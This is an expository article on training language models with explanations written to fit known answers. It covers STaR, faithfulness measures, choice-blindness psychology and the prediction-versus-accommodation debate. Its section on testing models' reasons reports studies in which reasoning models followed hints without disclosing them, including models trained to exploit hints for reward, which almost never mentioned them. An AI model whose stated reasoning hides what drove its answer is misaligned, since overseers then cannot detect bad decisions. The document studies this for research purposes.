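# Label-conditioned rationales: why explanations written to fit a known answer may not generalise to unseen cases

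## What it means to write an explanation for a known answer

A label-conditioned rationale is an explanation written to justify a correct answer that the writer, a person or a language model, already had. Developers train language models on many of these explanations, but the trained models must answer new questions and explain their answers without being given the answer first. Researchers disagree about how much this mismatch matters.

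*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. In STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, a language model learns from explanations it has written itself. One of the paper's prompts contains a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge: where do you put your grapes just before checking out? The prompt has two versions.

| Version | Options as the model reads them | Rationale that follows |
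|---|---|---|
| Answer not marked | mouth; grocery cart; super market; fruit basket; fruit market | Three sentences ending in "grocery cart (b)" |
| Answer marked | mouth; grocery cart (CORRECT); super market; fruit basket; fruit market | The same three sentences |

According to the rationale, the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout, a grocery cart "makes the most sense for holding grocery items" of the five choices, and the answer is therefore (b). Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) originally wrote it for their experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A reader with only those three sentences could not tell which version of the prompt they came from.

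The prompt gives the model the grapes question and a few others like it as worked examples, followed by a new question that the model has already got wrong. The correct option is marked in each question. The model writes a rationale for the new question in the style of the examples. Zelikman and colleagues then delete the mark and add the question, rationale and answer to the training set, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". In the next round of training, the model learns to produce the rationale and answer from the question alone.

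### Terms

A rationale here is a written explanation of why an answer is right, whether it is used as training text or generated by a model. Some papers use the word for phrases that an annotator marks in the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, calls those phrases "highlights" and calls written explanations "free-text explanations". The label is the recorded correct answer to a training case. In question answering and mathematics, "the answer" means the same thing.

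A label-conditioned rationale comes from a writer who saw the label and was told to justify it, whereas the writer of an answer-blind rationale saw only the case and had to reach an answer. A model is a hinted writer when it is given a question with its correct answer and asked for the reasoning. In papers, this practice is also called rationalization, answer-conditioned generation or reverse chain-of-thought generation.

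A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that leads to a final answer. Wei and colleagues chose the name partly because explanations usually come after the answer, and they wanted a term for text that comes before it. The order mattered in their experiments, where the model did about as well when it wrote its reasoning after the answer as when it wrote none. But a rationale that appears before the answer may still have been written by a writer that already knew it. In the grocery-cart procedure, the writer is given the answer as a hint and still puts the rationale first.

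The label can enter less obviously, through the explanations a model is trained on. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, trained one model to explain a question before it had been answered, which they called reasoning, and another to explain a given answer, which they called rationalization. The reasoning model never received the label as input, but the crowdworkers who wrote its training explanations could see the correct answer, so those explanations were label-conditioned.

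Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples. The teacher is the model that supplies the text (or, in some methods, the scores), and the student is the model that learns from it. They can be the same model, as in STaR. An unseen case is one that was not in the training data. For a student trained on CommonsenseQA, another five-option question about shopping would be unseen. A contract dispute would be both unseen and out-of-distribution, meaning it differs in kind from the training cases.

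Most pipelines also apply a keep-correct filter, which keeps a generated rationale only if it ends in the correct answer. How much this guarantees depends on who wrote the rationale and how easily faulty reasoning could reach the correct answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 answer-blind chains of thought for school mathematics problems, all with correct final answers, and found the reasoning sound in 48. A numerical answer is hard to reach by luck, but a random guess among five options is right one time in five. In an example from Zelikman and colleagues, a model was asked where one can gain knowledge other than from school or text. It restated the question and answered "meeting", which was the recorded answer, so the rationale would pass. The filter guarantees even less for a hinted writer, which was given the answer its rationale has to end with.

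### Why developers show the writer the answer

Labels are plentiful because exam keys, moderation decisions and test suites for code all supply them, usually as a by-product of other work, but written reasoning is scarce. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the shortage of step-by-step derivations as a significant bottleneck, while expert-checked pairs of question and answer abound. Wei and colleagues made a similar complaint four years earlier, saying that a large set of good rationales costs far more to produce than the input-output pairs used in ordinary machine learning.

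When a dataset has labels but no reasoning, the usual solution is to show a language model the correct labels and ask it to write the reasoning. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *GuardReasoner* to train a guard model, which classifies user prompts and model responses as harmful or harmless, to give reasons for its classifications. They had four datasets with about 130,000 labelled examples but no reasoning steps. They gave GPT-4o each prompt, the response and the correct labels, and asked it for the steps in between. It wrote about 460,000 steps, between three and four per example. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on the result, and after a second stage of training the largest beat GPT-4o, itself prompted to reason step by step, by 5.74 points on average across 13 benchmarks. The practice can evidently produce a good classifier, but the comparison doesn't show how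 the same Llama model would have done if trained on steps from a writer who had not seen the labels.

A hinted writer also nearly always produces an explanation that can be used for training. When an answer-blind writer fails a problem, the keep-correct filter leaves nothing to train on, so the training data has gaps on the hard problems that a developer most wants to cover. A model that learns only from its own successes therefore stops improving once it stops solving new problems, which is why Zelikman and colleagues introduced the hint. The writer could instead attempt each problem repeatedly, but ten attempts take roughly ten times as long as one.

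Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, had the same problem with a judge model, which reads several responses to a query, writes a critique and scores each response. On part of their data, the judge could hardly reach the right verdict in the attempts allowed, so they added the identity of the best response to the prompt. This gave them the missing critiques, but they noticed that the judge sometimes took shortcuts when given the hint, especially on reasoning tasks.

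### Three uses of a rationale

Whether such shortcuts matter depends on what the rationale is for. One use is to justify a decision already made. A moderator who has removed a post should give its author a reason, and the reason is good if it supports the removal. Wiegreffe and Marasović similarly describe the explanations in their 65 datasets as answers to the question of why a given input has a given label. Nobody can answer that question without knowing the label, so knowing it is harmless here, at least while the writer agrees with it. A writer who doubts the label may produce what Wiegreffe and Marasović call "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

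A rationale can also teach a method of deciding. A reader who wants to judge the next case, which has no label, may get little help from a sound justification. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats forever. The question is whether one can choose the starting point and line so that every point serves as a pivot infinitely often.

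The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced mathematics. It begins by choosing a line that splits the points into two roughly equal groups, then follows that line as it turns. Yet only a handful of contestants found it. According to Xiang and colleagues, most tried standard tools, such as the convex hull (the outer boundary of the set), without success, while those who solved it experimented with drawings and generalised from what they saw. The written solution includes none of that searching, and its first step looks arbitrary to anyone who does not yet know why it works. It is a complete justification, but as a lesson in solving such problems it leaves out most of the work. Xiang and colleagues argue that textbooks, and so the text that language models learn from, have the same gap throughout. They argue from examples, and their point applies to any polished solution, including one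 by an author who found the answer unaided. The omission is more likely when the writer is given the answer, because the writer may never have searched for it.

The remaining use is oversight. Because current models reason in ordinary language, an overseer can read the reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, an opportunity that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls unique but fragile. A customer who reads a bank's reasons for refusing a loan is in a similar position. In both cases, the reasons help only if they look different when the decision is bad. A model trained extensively to justify whatever answer it is given may write equally fluent reasons for a wrong one, in which case the overseer cannot use them to spot a bad decision.

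In practice, one text often serves all these purposes. GPT-4o wrote the GuardReasoner steps to justify labels that people had already assigned, the Llama models learned to classify from them, and the finished system prints similar steps for anyone checking its verdicts. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that researchers likewise use explanations of known labels to raise a model's accuracy or to train it to explain its own predictions. Because the same text is reused unchanged, a defect that was harmless in a justification can enter the training data unnoticed.

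### The argument in four premises

The case against training on label-conditioned rationales runs as follows.

1. An author who knows the answer writes a different rationale from an author who does not.
2. Some of the difference depends on information that the student will lack when it meets a new case.
3. Training passes that part of the difference on to the student.
4. What the student picks up lowers its performance on unseen cases, or makes the reasons it gives there less honest.

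The argument needs all four claims, and each can fail. For example, knowing the answer does not always change the writing. In column addition, with every digit and carry written out, someone who knows the sum fills in the same columns as someone who does not. Freer formats leave more room for the answer to affect the writing. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had one model write reasoning for the same 935 mathematics problems with and without the answer. The correct answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of the label-conditioned chains and 26.6% of the answer-blind ones. Since answer-blind chains can also state the answer early, an early answer does not prove that the model was given it.

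Premise 2 holds for some rationales and not for others. One CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the recorded answer is the train station. Nothing in the question favours it over the airport, so only the label could lead anyone to prefer it. A writer given the answer as a hint will still supply a reason, but the student will have no label. Another question asks what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen. If the hint merely reminds the writer that blotters absorb liquid, a student that also knows this can follow the rationale without the label.

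What the student learns depends partly on how strong a model it is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on long chains of thought, found that stronger models learned procedures that transferred to other subjects, while weaker ones seemed to copy surface features such as length. Lee and colleagues found that students also learned to give answers early. On test problems with no answer in the prompt, the student trained on label-conditioned chains put its own final answer early in 48.7% of its chains, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on answer-blind chains.

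The evidence on premise 4 seems to conflict, and much of the conflict comes from different baselines. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), training on rationales gave better results on unseen tasks than training on labels alone, especially for smaller models. In STaR, adding hinted rationales for the failed questions raised accuracy on held-out CommonsenseQA questions from 68.8% to 72.5%. Both results show that a rationale can be better than no rationale. The argument depends on a different comparison, with answer-blind rationales for the same problems. In that comparison, Lee and colleagues measured a large loss, from 95.1% to 78.9% on the competition mathematics test MATH-500. The same students showed no clear loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which have the same form as the grocery-cart question. Accuracy tests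 only part of the premise, since a student can choose the right option while the reasons it prints have little to do with how it chose.

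## Stated grounds and genuine grounds

A reason that a model gives for its answer can meet one of three standards and fail another. It is plausible if it convinces the reader, correct if it is true and supports the answer, and faithful if it matches what led the model to the answer, so that the stated grounds are the genuine grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many researchers confused plausibility with faithfulness. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines plausibility so that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the answer.

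All eight combinations are possible. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone whose debt repayments really do take 60% of their income.

| What moved the model | Reason it prints | Faithful | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The debt repayments | The debt repayments | yes | yes | yes |
| A missed payment, in the credit file by mistake | The missed payment | yes | yes | no |
| Small cash withdrawals before each payday, an odd-looking but real sign of trouble | The withdrawals | yes | no | yes |
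| The application arrived on a Tuesday | It arrived on a Tuesday | yes | no | no |
| The applicant's postcode | The debt repayments | no | yes | yes |
| The applicant's postcode | A missed payment that never happened | no | yes | no |
| The applicant's postcode | The withdrawals | no | no | yes |
| The applicant's postcode | It arrived on a Tuesday | no | no | no |

The hardest case to catch is one where a model refuses an application because of the postcode, but the stated reason is the applicant's real debts. A clerk who checks the debt figure will find it accurate and agree that it justifies a refusal. The clerk would discover the postcode's role only by changing it on the form and running the model again.

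Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because a person reading an explanation can report only whether it is convincing. They also rule out comparison with recorded labels, since a model's wrong answers need explaining too. They warn of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation is the model's reasoning. The same limits apply to training data, because neither keeping only explanations with correct answers nor having an expert check every step can show what led the writer to an explanation.

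Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because any readable explanation leaves out much of the computation. Researchers estimate it with proxies, such as deleting the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) describes validating these proxies as an open problem. The proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

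### The annotator's gap and the model's gap

Stated and genuine grounds can differ in the training text or in the model that learns from it. They differ in the training text when the label, rather than the stated reason, determines what the annotator writes. Asked where Billy waited for his wife, an annotator given the answer "train station" might explain that people wait at stations for arriving travellers. Given "airport", the same annotator would have said the same thing about airports.

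One way to test whether an explanation gives the writer's genuine grounds is to ask whether the writer would have defended a different answer just as willingly if given a different label. The result will depend on the writer and the question. For example, someone who adds up a column of figures before looking at the answer key will write the same working whatever the key says, and will object if the key is wrong.

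The model's gap arises when a trained system's explanation doesn't match how it reached its answer. A student model might choose the train station because "France" and "train" often occur together in its training text, then give an explanation about waiting for travellers. Evidence of the annotator's gap does not by itself show that the model's gap exists, or vice versa, because the former concerns how a person came to write a text and the latter concerns how a network computes an answer.

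### Reasons people give for their choices

People can sincerely give reasons that did not move them, even when nobody has told them what to choose. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had mattered.

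In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it, and both reasons may well have been true.

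Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Another weakness is that the studies show the influence only across a group, since some shoppers would have picked the right-most stockings anyway and nobody can tell which ones. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is supposed to be about.

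Self-reports are unreliable in some conditions and quite informative in others. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants chose between options with several attributes and then reported how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants described their method of choosing entirely correctly, two to three times as many as expected by chance.

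Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, observed people giving reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and no more than 26% when every later sign of detection was counted.

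Some participants explained their choice by features that only the wrong face had. Others cited something about the face they had chosen, so their original reasons had not always disappeared. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a similar rate of immediate detection, 16.9%, in a computerised version of the experiment in Singapore.

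The main objection is that people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents reported the change at once, but more than half reported it afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses pupil measurements and behaviour to argue that many participants detect the swap covertly. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed the effect was real. The interviews support him, but they cannot rule out that some participants noticed the swap and said nothing.

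People who don't notice that their answer was changed may still keep their original opinion. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) altered people's ratings of faces before asking them to justify the ratings. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes, but when they later tried to recall their original ratings, they gave the false one in only 3% of trials.

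This dispute matters less for training data than for psychology, because many participants gave fluent reasons for an outcome someone else had picked, whether or not they noticed. An annotator who is given a label does much the same, though openly and without necessarily being mistaken about anything. The shoppers had no label, so a rationale written without seeing the answer can also misreport its writer's grounds. Hiding the label therefore removes only one source of the mismatch.

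### How researchers test a model's reasons

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) was an early test of whether the labels models predict have any connection to the rationales they write. Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a small language model by today's standards, to produce a label and a rationale together. They used Rajani and colleagues' CommonsenseQA explanations and e-SNLI, a dataset of explanations for whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

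They first added random noise to the model's internal representation of the input. If the label and rationale depend on the same evidence, both should fail at about the same level of noise, and they did. In one example, the question was what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. Through moderate noise, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a suitable explanation. At the level where it stopped giving that answer, its explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger".

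Wiegreffe and colleagues then identified the input words that most influenced the label, hid them and retrained the model. This harmed the rationales more than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that most influenced the rationale likewise harmed the labels. They regard both results as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A label and a rationale can depend on the same words even if the rationale misdescribes how the model used them.

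A stronger check starts with a model whose reasoning is known to be post hoc, meaning that it comes after the decision. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) built such a model by fine-tuning OLMo-3-7B-Think on three kinds of puzzle, with 5,000 examples of each. They added the correct answer to every question, with an instruction to produce plausible reasoning for it. They trained a healthy comparison model on the same reasoning text, so the two models' training data differed only in the prompts.

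They tried three measures, each of which compares the probability of the model's answer before and after a change to its reasoning. Necessity removes the reasoning, Paraphrasability rewords it, and Substantivity replaces it with reasoning about an unrelated task. If *p* is the probability of the answer with the original reasoning and *q* is its probability without any, then

Necessity = (log *p* − log *q*) / −(log *p* + log *q*).

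Necessity is about 0.91 if removing the reasoning cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and zero if the probability stays at 0.9. Liu and colleagues expected only this measure to give a predictable signal for post-hoc reasoning. It detected the problem on all three puzzles, more clearly as training went on.

But the answer was in the prompt during both training and testing, so the model could copy it when the researchers removed the reasoning. A student trained on label-conditioned rationales has no answer to copy on an unseen case and may need its reasoning to find one. The experiment validates a measure for one kind of post-hoc reasoning, but it does not show that label-conditioned training produces that kind of reasoning.

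Researchers can use hints to study models that nobody has deliberately trained to reason post hoc. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an authority's opinion and metadata containing an answer key. For cases where the hint had influenced the answer, they counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged it.

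*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a disclosure rate of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers improved disclosure modestly, but the gains then levelled off. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found that they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8% of cases, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method of classifying the same outputs gave DeepSeek-R1 a rate of 94.8%, so these rates are hard to interpret without knowing the classification method.

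Whether an overseer sees an acknowledgement also depends on which text they can read. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion analysis of 10,506 cases where models followed misleading hints, found no acknowledgement in either the thinking or the answer in 11.8% of them.

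These models were in much the same position as a hinted writer, so the hint studies are direct evidence of how models write when they are given an answer. They are weaker evidence about a student that later learns from the text and gets no hint.

### Does the annotator's gap cause the model's gap?

One plausible mechanism is that a label-conditioned rationale may support the recorded answer from its first sentence. A student that learns to write this way must choose an answer before it starts, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out about models that write the rationale first. It therefore bases its choice on something other than the reasons it then gives.

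Experimental support comes from a much simpler task. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97, using chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. In some training chains, they replaced a number in the middle step, such as the 18 here, with a random one but kept the original final answer. After training, they changed the middle step in test chains and checked whether the network's answer changed too.

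Networks trained on few corrupted steps followed the altered step. Above a critical level of corruption, networks increasingly ignored that step and computed the answer from the original question. The corrupted chains resemble a bad label-conditioned rationale, in which the answer is right but the steps do not lead to it. But a competent writer's rationale usually does lead to the label, so a student has less to gain by ignoring it. The result supports the causal claim for incoherent rationales but does not settle it for coherent ones.

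The model's gap may also have other causes. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict the final answers of five ordinary instruction-tuned models from each model's internal activity just before it began to reason. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored above 0.9 on most tasks, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally helped accuracy most.

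When researchers pushed the internal activity towards the opposite answer, the models often switched to it and sometimes invented facts to support it, as when one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Label-conditioned text may have been in these models' training data, so the finding does not rule it out as a cause. But a simpler explanation for the pattern across tasks is that a model able to answer without reasoning may do so and add the reasoning anyway.

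Reinforcement learning may also make stated reasoning less faithful. *RFEval* (2026) compared versions of the same models after different kinds of final training and found that rewarding correct answers can have this effect. Jacovi and Goldberg raise the more general problem that training on written explanations teaches a model to produce similar text, without guaranteeing that the text reflects how the model decides. This problem applies to answer-blind rationales as much as to label-conditioned ones.

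An explanation written after the answer was known can still teach a way of reasoning that doesn't depend on knowing the answer. For example, a student can learn column addition from worked steps, even if whoever wrote them had first copied the sum from the answer key.

A gap between an annotator's stated and genuine grounds is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a similar gap in the model, though it could make one more common. Researchers could test this by taking pairs of student models like those Lee and colleagues trained, altering their reasoning on unseen cases and comparing how often their answers change to match. None of the experiments above included this comparison.

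### When an explanation should depend on the label

Some researchers want to strengthen the dependence of explanations on labels. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, hold that a faithful explanation must depend strongly on the label it explains. They divide the work between two teachers, according to the identity

P(label, explanation | input) = P(label | input) × P(explanation | input, label).

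The Predictor assigns a label to the input. The Rationalizer writes an explanation based on the input and the label. A student then learns from both to produce a label followed by an explanation.

To stop the Rationalizer from ignoring the label, Veerubhotla and colleagues add a penalty called masked label regularisation. They hide the label and measure the entropy of the Rationalizer's next-word predictions, which is high when it has little idea what to write. The training loss becomes

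L = L(explanation) − λ H(explanation | input with the label masked),

where H is the entropy and λ is 0.0001. Training thus rewards the Rationalizer for being uncertain whenever it has no label to explain.

Veerubhotla and colleagues tested whether the student wrote a different explanation for every possible label of an input. Averaged over three datasets, it did so for 88.7% of inputs with the penalty and 78.4% without it. One task was to identify which statement was nonsensical, "bats can fly perfectly" or "bats can ride bicycles". Without the penalty, the student explained that bats cannot ride bicycles, whichever statement was labelled nonsensical. With the penalty, it wrote "bats cannot fly" when the first statement was labelled nonsensical.

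That explanation is false, but Veerubhotla and colleagues consider the behaviour desirable in a system meant to show why it made a prediction. They have a good point when the decision has already been made. If the system has wrongly picked the flying bats, "bats cannot fly" exposes the mistake. A remark about bicycles hides it, because the remark would be the same whatever the system had picked and so cannot explain this choice.

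An explanation that depends on the label can still be unfaithful, because the Rationalizer receives the Predictor's choice but no information about how the Predictor made it. The penalty also made little difference to how well another model could predict the student's label when given the student's explanation. The average score rose from 7.62 to 7.88, while the score on e-SNLI fell from 6.01 to 4.54.

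To teach a model how to decide, the label has to depend on the reasons. The reasons must be available before the label, and changing them must be able to change it. Masked label regularisation trains the Rationalizer to be uncertain when the label is missing. The full method did raise the student's average accuracy slightly, from 68.1% with the best single-model self-training to 69.3%, so it need not make decisions worse. But the student writes its label before its explanation, so if it gets the bats example wrong, the explanation can't correct the answer.

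## Fitting a known result and predicting an unknown one

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory earns more trust by predicting a result than by accommodating it. A theory accommodates a result if its author designed it to fit that result, and predicts the result if it fits without being designed to. A theory can therefore predict a result that was already known. Astronomers knew about the slow drift in Mercury's orbit well before general relativity, but Einstein seems not to have used it in building the theory, so Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, treats the drift as a prediction. By the same definition, a label-conditioned rationale accommodates its label.

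The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a nineteenth-century debate on the subject. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that fulfilled predictions impress only "the ignorant vulgar". Philosophers now call Whewell's position predictivism.

One modern argument for trusting predictions more than fitted results, from Peter Lipton, is that people can fudge a theory to fit a result they already know. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off phlogiston, then learned that some substances gain weight when they burn. To save the theory, its defenders proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This explained the weight gain but clashed with their other beliefs about matter. A chemist who did not know the result would have had no reason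 to add anything so strange. Lipton adds that authors are poor judges of their own repairs and may find a fudge quite natural, so readers can treat it as a warning when a theory was made to fit evidence already known.

### A hundred rules and five cases

Some simple arithmetic shows how fitting can mislead even when nobody fudges. Suppose an analyst has 100 candidate rules for answering yes-or-no questions, and five past cases with known outcomes. All the rules are worthless. Each is right half the time by chance, independently of the others, so the probability that a particular rule gets all five cases right is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. The probability that at least one of the 100 does so is

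1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

An analyst who searches the list will almost certainly find a rule with a perfect record, and on average will find about three. Each still has only a 50% chance of being right on the sixth case.

A worthless rule named in advance would do no better on the sixth case than one chosen to fit the first five. But a perfect record is stronger evidence that a rule is genuine, meaning always right, if the rule was named in advance. Suppose the reader initially thinks the named rule is equally likely to be worthless or genuine. After five correct answers, the probability that it is genuine rises to 1/(1 + 1/32), or 97%. Now suppose the reader starts with even odds that the list of 100 contains one genuine rule, and learns only that the analyst has found a rule that fits. The analyst would probably have found one even if all 100 were worthless, so the probability rises only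 to about 51%. Even if the list does contain a genuine rule, the analyst may have picked a worthless one that also fits.

Cohen and Jensen, in *Overfitting Explained*, trace overfitting in machine learning to the same mistake. Many algorithms build a model by repeatedly taking the best of several components and testing whether it is good enough to add. The test compares its score with the scores expected from a single component chosen at random, but the best of many will usually score higher by luck alone. The algorithm therefore adds components it should leave out.

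Researchers can make the mistake too. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. The study reported several high correlations, but with so many pairs to compare, some were likely to appear by chance.

### Does it matter which came first?

The main objection to predictivism is that a hypothesis has the same content regardless of when its author wrote it. A rule gives the same answers on the five cases and on the sixth whether someone found it by searching or named it in advance. For this reason, John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" in 1921. He argued that a lucky guess gains nothing from having come before the evidence. People who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other ground for it, and this prior knowledge,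 combined with the evidence, makes the hypothesis credible.

The example of the hundred rules supports his view. Suppose that exactly one rule is genuine and that four have perfect records after five cases. A reader who can see all 100 records should give each of the four a one-in-four chance of being genuine, even if somebody picked one of them at random beforehand. But suppose the person who named a rule in advance had enough expertise to pick the genuine one half the time. If that rule is among the four, the person's expertise raises its chance of being genuine to about 97%.

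Some philosophers have gone much further than Whewell and denied that a result can ever support a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere reasoned that such a result never had a chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson answered that different data would have refuted that theory, even if its author might then have proposed another. In his example, someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and proposes that the unknown proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well. Dellsén adds that on Giere's view, a scientist who revised a successful theory to fit one more result would lose all the support the old version had.

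Most predictivists now defend a weaker claim, that the order of events is evidence of something else that matters, though they disagree about what. Patrick Maher imagined two people who each state the outcomes of 100 coin tosses. The first has watched 99 tosses, recites them and adds that the last will be heads. The second named all 100 outcomes in advance and has been right about the first 99. Their statements are identical, yet nearly everyone would rather bet on the second person's prediction for the last toss. Maher argues that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, since someone guessing would get them all right about once in 2⁹⁹ attempts.

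Marc Lange changed one detail of the story, making the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. In this version, the person who watched the tosses seems about as trustworthy as the person who called them in advance. In the original, the sequence looks random, so the first 99 outcomes give no visible reason to expect heads next, and the caller's success suggests a pattern that the reader has missed. When the reader can already see the pattern, they learn little from knowing who called the tosses in advance.

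Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober reach a similar result for statistical models. In their example, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two scientists have the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Annie risks overfitting, which here means matching the data more closely than a good theory would. Real data contain errors, and a theory that fits every error will predict badly.

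If a reader can see both models, there is a direct check. The Akaike information criterion estimates a model's accuracy on new data as

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. When a reader can compare the two scores, it no longer matters who predicted what. Penny's success helps when the reader does not know what the theories are or how the two scientists arrived at them, because it is then evidence that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it includes no safeguard against that risk.

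Roger White (2003) thinks that predicting a result still has some advantage over fitting a known one, even for a fully informed reader. He compares a theorist to an archer. Her theory's fit with a result is evidence that she aims well at the truth, unless she designed the theory to fit that result, in which case the design explains the fit. He argues that successful predictions remain informative even to experts, because they cannot be certain how reliable their instruments and standards of evidence are. John Worrall disagrees. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he finds no scientifically significant sense in which it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first.

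Accommodation can also have an advantage over prediction. A scientist who has publicly made a prediction has a motive to doctor the data if it fails. Someone who builds a hypothesis around existing data has no such motive, so Dellsén argues that accommodation is a sign that the data have not been doctored. This advantage can coexist with that of prediction, because it concerns the evidence rather than the hypothesis. Similarly, a writer of label-conditioned rationales who receives the label from someone else cannot change it to suit an attractive line of reasoning.

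Keynes is right if the reader can see every candidate explanation and every record. Readers seldom can, so knowing whether an explanation was written before or after the result was known helps them judge how much freedom the author had to make it fit.

### When fitting is harmless

That freedom depends first on the number of candidates. If the analyst had only three worthless rules to choose from, the probability that one would fit all five cases would fall from 96% to 9%. Mayo gives an example of the extreme case, in which there is no choice at all: calculating the average of a class's SAT scores. The result fits the scores by construction, but a false average could not have fitted them.

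Independent knowledge can also rule out candidates before the search begins. In Howson's urn example, fitting the data is safe because the way of drawing tickets leaves only one number to estimate. In Worrall's example from optics, physicists can calculate the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light from the light and dark bands it produces, but only by assuming that light is a wave. The bands support the resulting theory only if there is separate evidence for that assumption. The physicists can then use the wavelength to predict the result of a different experiment, and success there supports the wave theory as well.

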